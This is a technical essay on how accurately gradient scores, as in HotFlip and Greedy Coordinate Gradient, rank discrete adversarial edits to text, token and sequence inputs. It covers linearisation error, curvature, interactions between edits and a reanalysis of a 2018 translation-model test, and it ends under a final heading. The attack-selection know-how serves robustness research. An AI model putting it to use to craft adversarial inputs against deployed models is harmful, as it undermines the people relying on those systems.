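# How well gradients predict the effect of discrete adversarial edits: ranking, linearisation bias and the choice of attack

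## Discrete edits and the gradient score

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers make these inputs to find a model's weak points and to train more robust models. Attacks on images rely mostly on calculus, because a pixel's brightness can change by a very small amount. In text, the smallest possible change is to replace one symbol with another, such as an "a" with a "b". The same is true of DNA sequences and of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models take in. Graphs have a similar limit, because an edge can only be added or removed. These changes are called discrete edits.

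Changing a single letter can change a classifier's prediction. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to sort news stories into four topics, then changed one letter in a story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, the South African township. The classifier correctly labelled the original story World with 57% confidence, but labelled the edited version Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

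The usual measure of such damage is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. In the Soweto story, that probability fell from 0.57 to at most 0.05, so the loss rose from about 0.56 to at least 3.0. The real loss change of that edit is therefore at least 2.4. Attackers and people testing a model's worst-case performance both want the edit with the largest real loss change.

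### What it costs to try everything

The simplest way to find the most damaging edit is to run the model on every possible one. A text of L characters over an alphabet of V symbols has L(V − 1) single replacements, since each position can take any symbol except the one already there. Each replacement needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), so 200 characters and 70 symbols require 13,800 passes. Word replacements are far more numerous because vocabularies are larger. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacks word-based translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000, for which a twenty-word sentence has almost 800,000 single replacements.

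That computation finds only one edit. To find several that work well together, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising versions of the text at each of r steps. The search takes on the order of b·r·L·V forward passes with exact losses, but b·r forward and b·r backward passes with gradients. For the 200-character text, with the paper's beam of 10 and budget of 10% of the characters, that is 2.8 million forward passes with exact losses, compared with 200 forward and 200 backward passes with gradients.

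Exhaustive testing is sometimes feasible, since hardware can run many forward passes in parallel and a DNA sequence has only three possible replacements per position. But adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout a model's training, and testing every edit to every text would take far too much compute.

### The HotFlip estimate

The gradient is an alternative that takes far less computation. For a function of many numbers, it lists the partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each number increases while the others stay fixed. One backward pass through a neural network computes all of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a backward pass takes close to twice as much computation as a forward pass for typical deep networks, with the ratio ranging from one to three. Computing a gradient requires one pass of each kind, so it takes about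 as much computation as three runs of the model, compared with 13,800 runs without it.

A letter must be represented as numbers before we can take a derivative with respect to it. This is usually done with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the symbol present and a 0 for every other symbol. For example, with the alphabet {a, b, c}, the letter b becomes (0, 1, 0). A text of L characters from an alphabet of V symbols becomes L such vectors, or L·V numbers.

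Most language models use a token's number to look up its row in an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector per token, and this lookup has no derivative. But multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the matrix gives the same row, as *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains, and multiplication does have a derivative. The vector's entries also don't have to be 0 or 1. The loss still has a value when an entry is 0.97, though no text corresponds to it, so the loss has a slope in all L·V directions, including those for symbols that aren't currently at a given position.

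Write J(x) for the loss on input x, and let v be the edit vector, the edited input minus the original. The first-order approximation from calculus is

J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v

The left side is the real loss change. The right side is the gradient score. If the edit replaces symbol a by symbol b at position i, then v has −1 at the entry for a, +1 at the entry for b and zeros everywhere else, so only two terms of the product survive. With g(i, s) for the partial derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for symbol s at position i,

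gradient score = g(i, b) − g(i, a)

With HotFlip's formula, the attacker computes the gradient once, does one subtraction per candidate and picks the largest result. The formula is an approximation that is reliable for very small changes to the input, but replacing one symbol with another is a larger change.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. The text is "ab", the alphabet is {a, b, c}, and the backward pass has returned these derivatives:

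| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (holds a) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Position 2 (holds b) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

There are 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 single replacements. At position 1, a→b scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and a→c scores −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. At position 2, b→a scores 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and b→c scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The replacement a→b at position 1 has the highest score, although the largest derivative in the table, 0.8, is at position 2.

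The subtraction matters only when comparing candidates at different positions, because the same amount is subtracted for every candidate at a given position. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used method for optimising prompts, relies on this. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, the method picks a position at random and then, to reduce the loss, draws replacements from the tokens with the lowest derivatives, without any subtraction.

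### Insertions, deletions and swaps

HotFlip treats other edits as several replacements at once. It lays a text out as a grid of words, each with a fixed number of character slots and blanks at the end. Inserting an "r" after the "c" of "cat" changes the second slot from "a" to "r", the third from "t" to "a", and the fourth from blank to "t". The score of the insertion is the sum of the scores of these three replacements. Deleting the "a" from "cat" takes two replacements, a→t and t→blank. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) added the swap of two neighbouring characters, which is always two replacements.

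In the example above, swapping "ab" into "ba" means a→b at position 1 and b→a at position 2, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, higher than any one replacement. But the swap also has a longer vector, and longer vectors can reach higher scores, so HotFlip divides each score by the length of its vector, which is √(2N) for an edit made of N replacements. The swap then scores 0.4/2 = 0.20, and a→b alone scores 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21 and ranks higher. Normalising may not matter much in practice, since Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tried two ways of doing it in their translation work and found little impact.

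HotFlip also scores an insertion differently from a series of separate edits. In a series, it recomputes the gradient after each edit and adds up the scores, so each score is based on the current text. Within one insertion, it scores all the replacements using a single gradient, computed before any of them is made. *HotFlip* also reports that insertions and deletions take longer to generate, by a factor equal to the number of slots per word. *White-to-Black* (2019), which trained a second model to imitate HotFlip's attacks, left out insertions and deletions for simplicity.

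### The same score in embedding form

Later papers mostly write the formula differently. Let E(s) be the embedding of symbol s, and h(i) the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. Since the embedding is the one-hot vector times the matrix, the chain rule gives g(i, s) = E(s) · h(i). Subtract, and the score becomes

gradient score = (E(b) − E(a)) · h(i)

or, in words, new embedding minus old, times the gradient. This is the version in Michel and colleagues, who point out that a single matrix multiplication scores every word of the vocabulary at every position, and that it costs no more than the model's own last step of computing a score for each possible output word.

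The two forms give identical numbers, but they differ in the length of the step each replacement takes. Every step between one-hot vectors has length √2, while steps between embeddings vary in length, which affects where the estimate is likely to fail. Michel and colleagues also found that their attacks improved when they kept only the sign of each gradient entry, which implies that the plain score was not the best available ranking.

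In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) apply the formula far from its original purpose, to stop outsiders from training a small "student" model on the written reasoning of a large one. One of their methods uses it to estimate how much each possible token replacement in the reasoning would raise the test loss of a stand-in student, makes the highest-scoring replacement, and repeats until it has changed 30 tokens. This method had limited effect. They suspect that 30 tokens were too few, since another of their gradient methods changed more than 100 on average. They may be right, but a poor ranking of replacements could also explain the weak result.

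Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use the gradient score to estimate how much each token contributes when a reward model grades whole steps of reasoning. They define a token's contribution as the drop in reward when a neutral filler token replaces it. Computing this exactly takes one forward pass per token, but the embedding formula, with reward in place of loss, estimates it for all tokens with one forward and one backward pass. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained this way averaged 53.8% on seven benchmarks, against 50.6% when every token in a step received the same reward. They warn that the scores can be noisy, and they keep the step's own reward as a baseline to limit the harm.

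### Size, order and the top of the list

These two projects use the same formula in different ways. Wu and colleagues use the magnitudes of the scores as weights, so it matters whether the scores are proportional to the effects. Ma and colleagues only take the best-scoring candidate each time, so their choice would be the same if every score were ten times too small.

The gradient score can predict the effect of an edit in three senses: it can predict the size of the loss change, rank the candidates in the right order, or put a good edit near the top. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, and researchers mostly report statistics that address the second.

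Take five invented edits:

| Edit | Gradient score | Real loss change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.5 | 3.4 |

The gradient score ranks the edits in the correct order, but the effect sizes it predicts are very inaccurate further down the list. For E, the edit an attacker cares about most, the score is 2.9 too low.

The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With x for the scores, y for the real changes and a bar for the mean,

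r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.84. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, where the smallest value is ranked 1, the next 2, and so on. If there are no ties, it reduces to 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Every d in the table is zero, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou used the Spearman correlation to check the gradient score on a translation model and got 0.61.

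Neither correlation measures how accurately the score predicts the size of the loss change. If every real loss change were exactly ten times its score, both correlations would be 1, but every prediction would be off by a factor of ten. To judge size, one has to look at the linearisation error for each edit, which is the real loss change minus the score.

Medical statisticians also have to judge substitutes for measurements that are difficult to make. In *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, Rudvik and Månsson (2018) discuss simple blood-test formulas that replace a slow and invasive procedure, and argue that correlation with the procedure isn't enough to validate a formula. They show simulated data with a perfectly monotonic increasing relation but a Pearson correlation of only 0.78. They say that bias can do harm if it varies over the range, but not if it is constant.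 They also point out that correlation generally rises when the measurements cover a wider range. A test set that mixes harmless edits with devastating ones will therefore tend to make the gradient score look better than it is at the attacker's actual task, which is to choose among the devastating ones.

The Spearman correlation also does not depend on where in the list a mistake falls. Swapping the scores of A and B in the table lowers it from 1 to 0.9, but the attacker still picks E, the best edit. Swapping the scores of D and E lowers the correlation by the same amount, but the attacker then picks D and gets a loss increase of 0.9 when 3.4 was available. Running the model on the two edits with the best scores would recover E with two forward passes.

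## Why the linear estimate errs

The gradient score multiplies the slope of the loss at the current input by the full length of the edit. This would give the real loss change if the slope stayed the same all the way to the edited input. In a neural network the slope rarely stays the same, and its change along the way accounts for the whole linearisation error.

### The slope along an edit

Picture the straight line from the old input x to the new input x + v. The points on it are x + tv, with t running from 0 to 1. Three tenths of the way along, a position that is changing from "a" to "b" has 0.7 in the entry for "a" and 0.3 in the entry for "b". At each point, the slope of the loss in the direction of the edit is ∇J(x + tv) · v. Adding up the slope over the whole line gives the total rise:

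J(x + v) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇J(x + tv) · v dt

The identity is exact for any loss with a continuous gradient. *From Derivatives to Exact Sequence Substitution Effects in Dynamic Programming* (Asai, 2026) uses it to explain why a derivative generally can't give the exact effect of changing a letter in a biological sequence.

The gradient score uses only the slope at t = 0. One fix is to average the gradient over several points on the line, which gives the path gradient. Researchers have tried this on graphs and nucleotide sequences. With enough points, the path gradient multiplied by v gets arbitrarily close to the real loss change. But each candidate edit has its own line and needs its own gradients, and even one gradient takes more computation than the single run that would give the exact answer. The path gradient therefore saves computation only if many candidates can share the same points.

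### How large the error can be

Subtracting the score from the identity leaves

error = ∫₀¹ [∇J(x + tv) − ∇J(x)] · v dt

The slope changes because the loss curves. Curvature near the start of the line alters the slope for nearly the whole journey, while curvature near the end hardly matters, so curvature at point t counts with weight 1 − t:

error = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) vᵀH(x + tv)v dt

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If H is constant along the line, the error is ½vᵀHv. When a is replaced by b, v has only two non-zero entries, so vᵀHv = H(a,a) + H(b,b) − 2H(a,b), where the entries of H are those for the edited position.

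A limit on how fast the gradient can change also limits the error. The gradient is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L times d. (L is now a constant of the loss function, not the length of a text.) At point t the input has moved by t|v|, so the slope along the edit has changed by at most Lt|v|². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

|error| ≤ L|v|²/2

*Estimate Sequences for Variance-Reduced Stochastic Composite Optimization* (2019) credits this classical result to Nesterov. For a one-hot replacement, |v|² = 2, so the bound is L. For N replacements at different positions, the bound is LN.

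In the embedding form, |v|² is the squared distance between the old and new embeddings, and L describes the loss as a function of embeddings. The error is the same in both forms, but the embedding form gives a smaller bound when the two embeddings are close, which is one reason to trust the score more for those replacements.

The bound guarantees the order of two one-hot replacements only if their scores differ by more than 2L, since one score could be too high by L and the other too low by L. This guarantee is rarely useful in practice, because L has to cover the worst point on the line and nobody knows its value for a large network. Many networks also use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The gradient jumps where such a unit switches on, so these networks have no finite L.

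The bound does show that the error can grow with the square of the step length. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tests the effect of step size on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, by changing the model's parameters instead of its input. For 100 factual examples, the experiment moved the parameters of one layer along the gradient of a chosen output and compared the predicted change in that output with the actual one. The two agreed closely for steps of length up to 0.01, but the prediction failed at 0.1. These lengths aren't comparable with the √2 of a one-hot replacement, since parameters and inputs have different scales. But the step for replacing a letter has a fixed length, so it can't be shortened to reduce the error, as a step in the parameters can.

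### Too low or too high

A loss is convex along the line if its slope never falls as t increases. The score then uses the smallest slope on the line, so it is too low, or at best exactly right. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give a short proof. Convexity means that going a fraction t of the way produces at most a fraction t of the total change, so

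[J(x + tv) − J(x)] / t ≤ J(x + v) − J(x)

As t approaches zero, the left side becomes the gradient score. If the loss is concave, meaning its slope never increases, the inequality reverses and the score is too high. Only the loss's shape along the line of the edit matters, and the same loss can be convex along one edit and concave along another.

The loss of a two-class classifier shows how large the effect can get. Let the margin m be the model's raw output for the right class minus its raw output for the wrong one. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is convex, with slope −1/(1 + eᵐ). At m = 3 the model gives the right class a probability of 95%, and at m = −3 only 5%. Suppose that the margin itself changes at a constant rate along each edit:

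| Starting margin | Change in margin | Gradient score | Real loss change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0.095 | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| 3 | −6 | 0.285 | 3.000 | 2.715 |
| −3 | +2 | −1.905 | −1.735 | 0.170 |
| −3 | +6 | −5.715 | −3.000 | 2.715 |

An attacker usually starts with a text that the model classifies correctly and confidently, as in the top two rows. The loss is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.047 per unit of margin. The edit that turns a confident right answer into a confident wrong one gets a score of 0.285, less than a tenth of its real effect. The scores rank the two edits correctly, but they differ by only 0.19, while the real changes differ by 2.7. Slopes taken at the midpoint of each edit would have predicted 0.238 and 3.000, so most of the error comes from taking the slope at the starting point.

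In the bottom two rows, the model is wrong and the edits correct it. The slope is steep at the start, and the score extends it in a straight line even though the loss can't fall below zero. The scores are 3.8 apart, while the real changes are only 1.3 apart. Variance shrinkage therefore doesn't always occur, even for a convex loss.

The errors are identical for the two starting points because ln(1 + eᵐ) = m + ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The two cases therefore differ only by a linear term, which the score predicts exactly.

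The estimate also improves once an attack has succeeded. From m = −3, lowering the margin by a further 2 or 6 adds 1.958 or 5.952 to the loss. The linear estimates are 1.905 and 5.715, within 4% of the actual increases. If an attacker makes several edits in a row and recomputes the gradient each time, the estimate may be worst for the edit that changes the model's prediction.

In a deep network the margin doesn't change at a constant rate. Write ℓ(m) for the loss as a function of the margin, and use primes on ℓ for derivatives in m and primes on m for derivatives along the edit's line. The chain rule gives

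curvature of the loss = ℓ″(m)·(m′)² + ℓ′(m)·m″

The term ℓ″(m)·(m′)² comes from the shape of the loss and is never negative, so it can only make the score too low. The other term comes from the network and can have either sign. Suppose the margin starts at −3 and begins to fall at a rate that would lower it by 12, but a hidden unit saturates and the margin falls by only 4. The score is 11.4, while the real loss change is about 4.0. The opposite happens when the edit switches on a rectified linear unit that was off. No gradient passes through the unit while it is off, so its whole contribution is missing from the score.

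### What determines the spread

The real loss change is the score plus the error, so across a set of candidate edits

Var(real) = Var(score) + Var(error) + 2Cov(score, error)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the covariance is positive when high scores tend to go with high errors. Scores are less spread out than the real changes exactly when Var(error) + 2Cov(score, error) is positive. The four edits in the table above fall on both sides of this condition:

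| Starting margin | Var(score) | Var(error) | 2Cov(score, error) | Var(real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.009 | 1.620 | 0.241 | 1.871 |
| −3 | 3.630 | 1.620 | −4.850 | 0.400 |

At m = −3, the most negative score has the largest positive error, which makes the covariance between the scores and the errors negative enough to outweigh the variance of the errors.

If the errors are uncorrelated with the scores, shrinkage always follows, because the real changes contain all the variation of the scores plus that of the errors. So the shrinkage that Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou noticed in their translation model doesn't by itself show whether the ranking is good, since both a convex loss with a perfect ranking and pure noise produce it.

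### What changes the order

To tell these cases apart, fit a straight line to the real changes:

real loss change = α + β × score + scatter

The constant α is an offset shared by all the edits. A β above 1 means that the scores are compressed relative to the actual effects. The scatter is the remaining error, which differs from edit to edit. Neither the offset nor the scale changes the ranking of the edits, as long as β is positive. Both are easy to correct by running the model on a few dozen edits, fitting the line, and applying it to the rest. Scatter can't be corrected this way, because measuring it for an edit requires running the model on that edit.

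If two edits have scores of 0.30 and 0.25 and both scores are too low by 0.20, the real changes are 0.50 and 0.45, and the ranking is still correct. If instead the first score is too high by 0.10 and the second too low by 0.20, the real changes are 0.20 and 0.45, and the attacker picks the worse edit. The order flips because the errors differ by 0.30 and the scores by only 0.05. Candidates near the top of a long list often have nearly equal scores, so small differences in error can decide which one ranks first.

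A curved relation between score and real change preserves the order of the edits if it always rises. If it turns downwards, it can reverse the order even with no scatter around the curve. For example, if the real change were always s(1 − s) for a score s, an edit scoring 0.9 would add 0.09 to the loss and one scoring 0.5 would add 0.25.

An influence function predicts, without retraining, how a model would change if some of its training examples were removed. Like the gradient score, it is a first-order estimate. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested influence functions on groups making up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The predictions were consistently too small, with large absolute and relative errors, but they correlated highly with the actual effects. This suggests that first-order estimates may still be useful for ranking, though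 removing training data is a different problem from editing an input.

In the two-class example the loss curve can't produce scatter. All the candidates start from the same margin, and the real loss change always grows with the fall in the margin. With three or more classes this protection disappears. Suppose a classifier's raw outputs are 5 for the right class, 2 for class B and 0 for class C. The usual loss is the logarithm of 1 + e^(B − right) + e^(C − right), where the names stand for the outputs, and its slope in each wrong class's output is that class's probability: 4.7% for B and 0.64% for C. One edit raises B's output by 1, and another raises C's by 6:

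| Edit | Gradient score | Real loss change |
|---|---|---|
| B's output + 1 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| C's output + 6 | 0.038 | 1.272 |

The score ranks the wrong edit first, even though the outputs change at a constant rate and the loss is convex. Convexity makes both scores too low, but by very different amounts. The underestimate is larger for the edit that promotes an answer to which the model had given almost no probability. A language model assigns tiny probabilities to nearly all of its tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so there are many opportunities for this mistake.

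### Several edits at once

The gradient score of two edits together is the sum of their separate scores, but the real loss changes don't add up this way. Take a classifier that correctly reads "the film was very good" as positive, with a loss of 0.1. Suppose that replacing "very" with "not" raises the loss to 2.1 and replacing "good" with "bad" raises it to 2.6. Making both replacements gives "the film was not bad", which is fairly positive again, and the loss is 0.6. The separate changes of 2.0 and 2.5 add up to 4.5, but the joint change is 0.5. The interaction between the two edits is the joint change minus that sum, or −4.0.

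For edits v₁ and v₂ at different positions, the interaction is

∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ v₁ᵀ H(x + sv₁ + tv₂) v₂ ds dt

or v₁ᵀHv₂ if the Hessian is constant. This is a cross term, built from second derivatives that link the two positions. The error of a joint edit consists of the errors of the separate edits plus the interactions. Running the model on each edit separately removes the separate errors and leaves the interactions untouched. With 20 edits there are 190 pairs, and groups of three or more can interact as well.

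HotFlip avoids some of this error in a series of edits because it recomputes the gradient after each one. But it scores an insertion from a single gradient, so its estimate for adding the "r" to "cat", which takes three replacements, omits three pairwise interactions between neighbouring letters. This should make the errors larger for insertions and deletions than for single replacements.

The same limitation arises in programs that sample from discrete distributions, many of which use the gradient score to choose their next move. Rhodes and Gutmann (2022), in *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces*, list the missing second-order interactions among the weaknesses of an earlier sampler of this kind. Zhou and Tan (2025), in *Preconditioned Discrete-HAMS*, likewise criticise first-order approximations for treating positions as independent. Both papers add a quadratic term.

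The full Hessian is too large to use here. A 200-character text over 70 symbols has 14,000 one-hot entries, so its Hessian has 196 million. Rhodes and Gutmann instead use one fixed matrix for all states, which they estimate from samples drawn early in the run and then rescale. Zhou and Tan also use a fixed matrix, and their sampler beat first-order ones on several test distributions. One of these has a purely quadratic exponent, so a fixed matrix can capture its curvature exactly. A text model's curvature changes with the text, so a fixed matrix is likely to help less.

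Computing the curvature separately for each edit doesn't help either, because it takes more computation than running the model on the edited text. The gain from a second-order term also depends on the size of the change. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), adding the term to influence functions brought predictions closer to the effects of removing large groups of randomly chosen training examples, but made little difference for small groups.

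### When the score is exact

The linear estimate's error depends on the loss between valid inputs, which the loss at valid inputs doesn't determine. For example, if x can only be 0 or 1, the functions x and x² are equal at every valid input, and changing x from 0 to 1 raises both by 1. But their slopes at x = 0 are 1 and 0, so the linear estimate is exactly right for x and predicts no change for x².

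There is always a way of filling in the gaps that makes the score exact for single edits. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation*, describe it for functions of on/off switches. For one switch, it is the straight line (1 − x)f(0) + x·f(1). For several, it is the multilinear extension, a weighted average of f over all settings of the switches:

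F(x) = Σ f(S) · ∏ xᵢ · ∏ (1 − xⱼ)

The sum is over every set S of switches that are on, where i indexes the switches in S and j indexes the rest. F is linear in each switch when the others are fixed, so its derivative with respect to a switch equals the exact effect of flipping that switch. The method also extends to positions with more than two symbols. However, it doesn't save computation over exhaustive testing, because computing these derivatives requires evaluating the original function after each possible flip.

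Some models are already multilinear. A hidden Markov model, long a standard tool for DNA and protein sequences, treats a sequence as the output of a chain of hidden states, each of which emits one letter. The probability Z of a sequence is a sum over all paths through the states. Every path emits the letter at position i once, so every term contains exactly one factor that depends on that letter. Z is therefore linear in the one-hot vector at position i, and the gradient score for any single replacement is exact. Asai compared these scores with full recomputation on a small model, and the largest discrepancy was 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of Z, which is rounding error.

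The property fails when one letter influences several factors that the model multiplies together. Asai's simplest example is Z = ρ², where ρ is a factor that depends on the letter. If a replacement raises ρ from 1 to 3, the derivative predicts an increase of 4, but the real increase is 8. Standard energy models of RNA folding have this problem because one letter affects overlapping pieces of the folded structure. Transformers have it too, because their attention layers multiply quantities that depend on the same token. Their output therefore isn't linear in that token's one-hot vector, even before the loss is applied.

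A loss is normally −ln Z, and taking the logarithm reintroduces the error. If a replacement changes Z by a fraction r, the first-order estimate of the change in ln Z is r, but the real change is ln(1 + r). In Asai's example, a three-state model of an eight-letter RNA sequence, the largest gap is 0.58 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Replacing U with C at the fourth position produces this gap, with an estimated change in ln Z of +1.49 and a real change of +0.91.

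The linear estimate still ranks single replacements perfectly here, because all the candidates start from the same Z and ln(1 + r) always rises with r. Anyone who knows that the model has this form can also undo the logarithm's distortion by computing ln(1 + r) from the score.

When two replacements occur together, the cross term remains even without the logarithm. In the same eight-letter example, the sum of the two separate changes in Z differed from the joint change by up to 0.96 times the original Z. Adding the exact effects of single edits can therefore still give a large error for a pair.

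### The cost of the same error in sampling

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that looks like a guarantee for the gradient score. The theorem concerns sampling discrete states x with probability proportional to e^f(x). The sampler repeatedly proposes a nearby state x′, then accepts or rejects it using the exact value of f(x′). Weighting each neighbour by exp(½[f(x′) − f(x)]) makes the proposals efficient, but it requires evaluating f at every neighbour. The paper's method, Gibbs-with-Gradients, replaces the difference f(x′) − f(x) with the gradient score.

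The theorem assumes that f has an L-Lipschitz gradient. Let D be the largest distance from any state to a neighbour that the sampler may propose, and set

c = exp(−LD²/2)

The theorem compares Gibbs-with-Gradients with the sampler that uses exact differences, and it covers two measures of efficiency. The spectral gap, which is larger for samplers that forget their starting point sooner, is at least c times that of the exact sampler. The asymptotic variance measures how noisy an average of some quantity h is over a long run. It satisfies

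Var(gradient) ≤ Var(exact)/c + ((1 − c)/c) · Var(h)

where Var(h) is the ordinary variance of h under the distribution.

The proof starts from the bound on the linearisation error, which puts each score within LD²/2 of the real difference. The proposal halves the score, so each weight is off by a factor of at most exp(LD²/4). The sampler then divides by the sum of the weights, which can be off by the same factor. Any move is therefore at least c times as likely as under the exact sampler, and the two results follow from this by a theorem in Zanella's *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (2017).

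For one-hot replacements D² = 2, so c = e^(−L). With L = 10, c is 0.000045, which is too small for the guarantee to be useful. The bound can also greatly overstate the loss of efficiency. Grathwohl and colleagues calculate c = 0.67 for an Ising model, a grid of on/off magnets in which neighbours influence each other. The gradient version actually loses no efficiency per step in this model, because no magnet interacts with itself, so f is linear in each magnet and the scores for single flips are exact.

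Even a good value of c guarantees little about ranking. With one-hot replacements and L = 0.5, c is 0.61, which is a respectable guarantee for a sampler. But each score may be wrong by up to 0.5, so candidates whose scores differ by almost 1 could be in the wrong order, and an attacker who takes the top one could get up to 1 unit less loss than the best candidate would give. The sampler tolerates such mistakes because it chooses at random among many candidates and checks each proposal against the exact f, whereas an attacker who simply makes the highest-scoring edit does neither. Bad scores slow the sampler down, but it still converges to the right distribution.

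Sampling can also be inefficient even when the gradient ranks the edits perfectly. If f is the loss, the sampler favours high-loss texts. For the two edits from m = 3, it would propose the stronger edit 3.9 times as often as the weaker one using exact differences, but only 1.1 times as often using gradient scores. An attacker who chose the edit with the higher gradient score would still pick the stronger edit.

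## The 2018 measurement on character-level translation

The size of these errors in a trained network has to be measured. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou ran a short check in 2018, before using the gradient score to attack translation models, and obtained the Spearman correlation of 0.61. Transformers have since replaced the kind of model they tested, so the number may not apply to current systems. The design of the test still matters, because it ranked sentences, whereas an attacker has to rank edits.

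### The model and the data

The model takes characters as input and outputs words. Convolutions, small filters that slide along each source word, detect short runs of letters. Highway layers, which transform part of their input and let the rest through unchanged, then refine the result into one vector per word. Recurrent layers process these vectors in order, and a decoder generates the translation one word at a time from a vocabulary of about 66,000 English words.

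In this design any string of letters gets a vector, even a misspelling the model has never seen, and changing one letter can move the vector a long way. Ebrahimi's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), gives examples from a text classifier with the same kind of character layers. In one, changing "Alps" to "llps" produced a vector whose nearest neighbours included "lips", "laps" and "legs". The linear estimate of such a jump's effect uses only the gradient at the correct spelling.

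The data were transcripts of TED talks from the 2016 evaluation campaign of IWSLT, a workshop on translating spoken language. The German–English part has 210,000 training pairs and about 1,100 test sentences. The model scored 31.8 BLEU on the unedited German test set, which was competitive with the campaign's entries. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou allowed a character change only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary. This rule excludes changing "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), which ought to change the translation, so a different translation would not count as an error by the model. Their result therefore covers only flips that create misspellings.

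### The test

For each German test sentence, the researchers computed the gradient once and found the highest-scoring flip in each word. They made all these flips together, so a 20-word sentence received 20 flips, and the estimated change in loss was the sum of the 20 scores. They measured the actual change by running the model on the edited sentence and subtracting the original log-loss, which is itself a sum over individual words.

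The histogram of estimated increases was narrower than that of real increases, which Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou attributed to linearisation bias. They also drew a scatter plot of the two quantities with a fitted line, and called the correlation of 0.61 moderately positive. They concluded that the gradient score can be used to rank adversarial edits. Ebrahimi's thesis repeats the plots, the correlation and the conclusion.

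If the data were normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.61 would mean that the score orders a random pair correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With one point for each of roughly 1,100 sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.65, so chance is not a serious concern. It is harder to determine what the pairs consist of.

### Ranking sentences and ranking edits

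Each point in the scatter plot appears to be a sentence, because both quantities are sums over a sentence. The model ran on only one edited version of each, so the test never compared two edits of the same sentence. It shows that the score can help predict which sentences will be most affected when every word gets its best-scored flip. This would help a tester choose which of a thousand texts to attack. But an attacker with a single text needs to know which flip is most damaging, and a correlation across texts can be badly misleading about that.

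Six invented edits to two sentences show how:

| Sentence | Edit | Gradient score | Real loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A | 1 | 3 |
| Short | B | 2 | 2 |
| Short | C | 3 | 1 |
| Long | D | 11 | 13 |
| Long | E | 12 | 12 |
| Long | F | 13 | 11 |

The Spearman correlation over all six edits is 0.54, close to the published figure. Within each sentence it is −1, so an attacker who relied on the score would always pick the worst edit.

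Differences in the model's confidence between sentences could instead have made 0.61 an underestimate of how well the score ranks edits within a sentence. In the two-class example, an edit that lowers the margin by 6 from a confident right answer scores 0.285 and adds 3.000 to the loss. An edit that lowers it by 2 from a confident wrong answer scores 1.905 and adds 1.958. The score ranks the second edit higher although the first adds more to the loss, even though it ranks the edits to each text perfectly.

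Sentence length probably pushed the other way. The paper doesn't analyse this effect, but a simple model gives an idea of its size. Suppose that the score tells us nothing about individual flips: within a sentence, scores and real changes are independent. Suppose also that both are positive on average, that the effects of flips add up, and that the standard deviation of each quantity is k times its mean. If N is the number of words in a sentence, the correlation between the two totals is

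r = Var(N) / (Var(N) + k² · mean(N))

For sentences that average 20 words with a standard deviation of 10, k = 1 gives a Pearson correlation of 0.83, and k = 1.8 gives 0.61. Spearman correlations should be similar. A score that is useless for choosing between flips could therefore have produced the published number, because long sentences have more flips to add up. Dividing both totals by the number of words would have removed most of this effect.

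### Top-scored flips, made all at once

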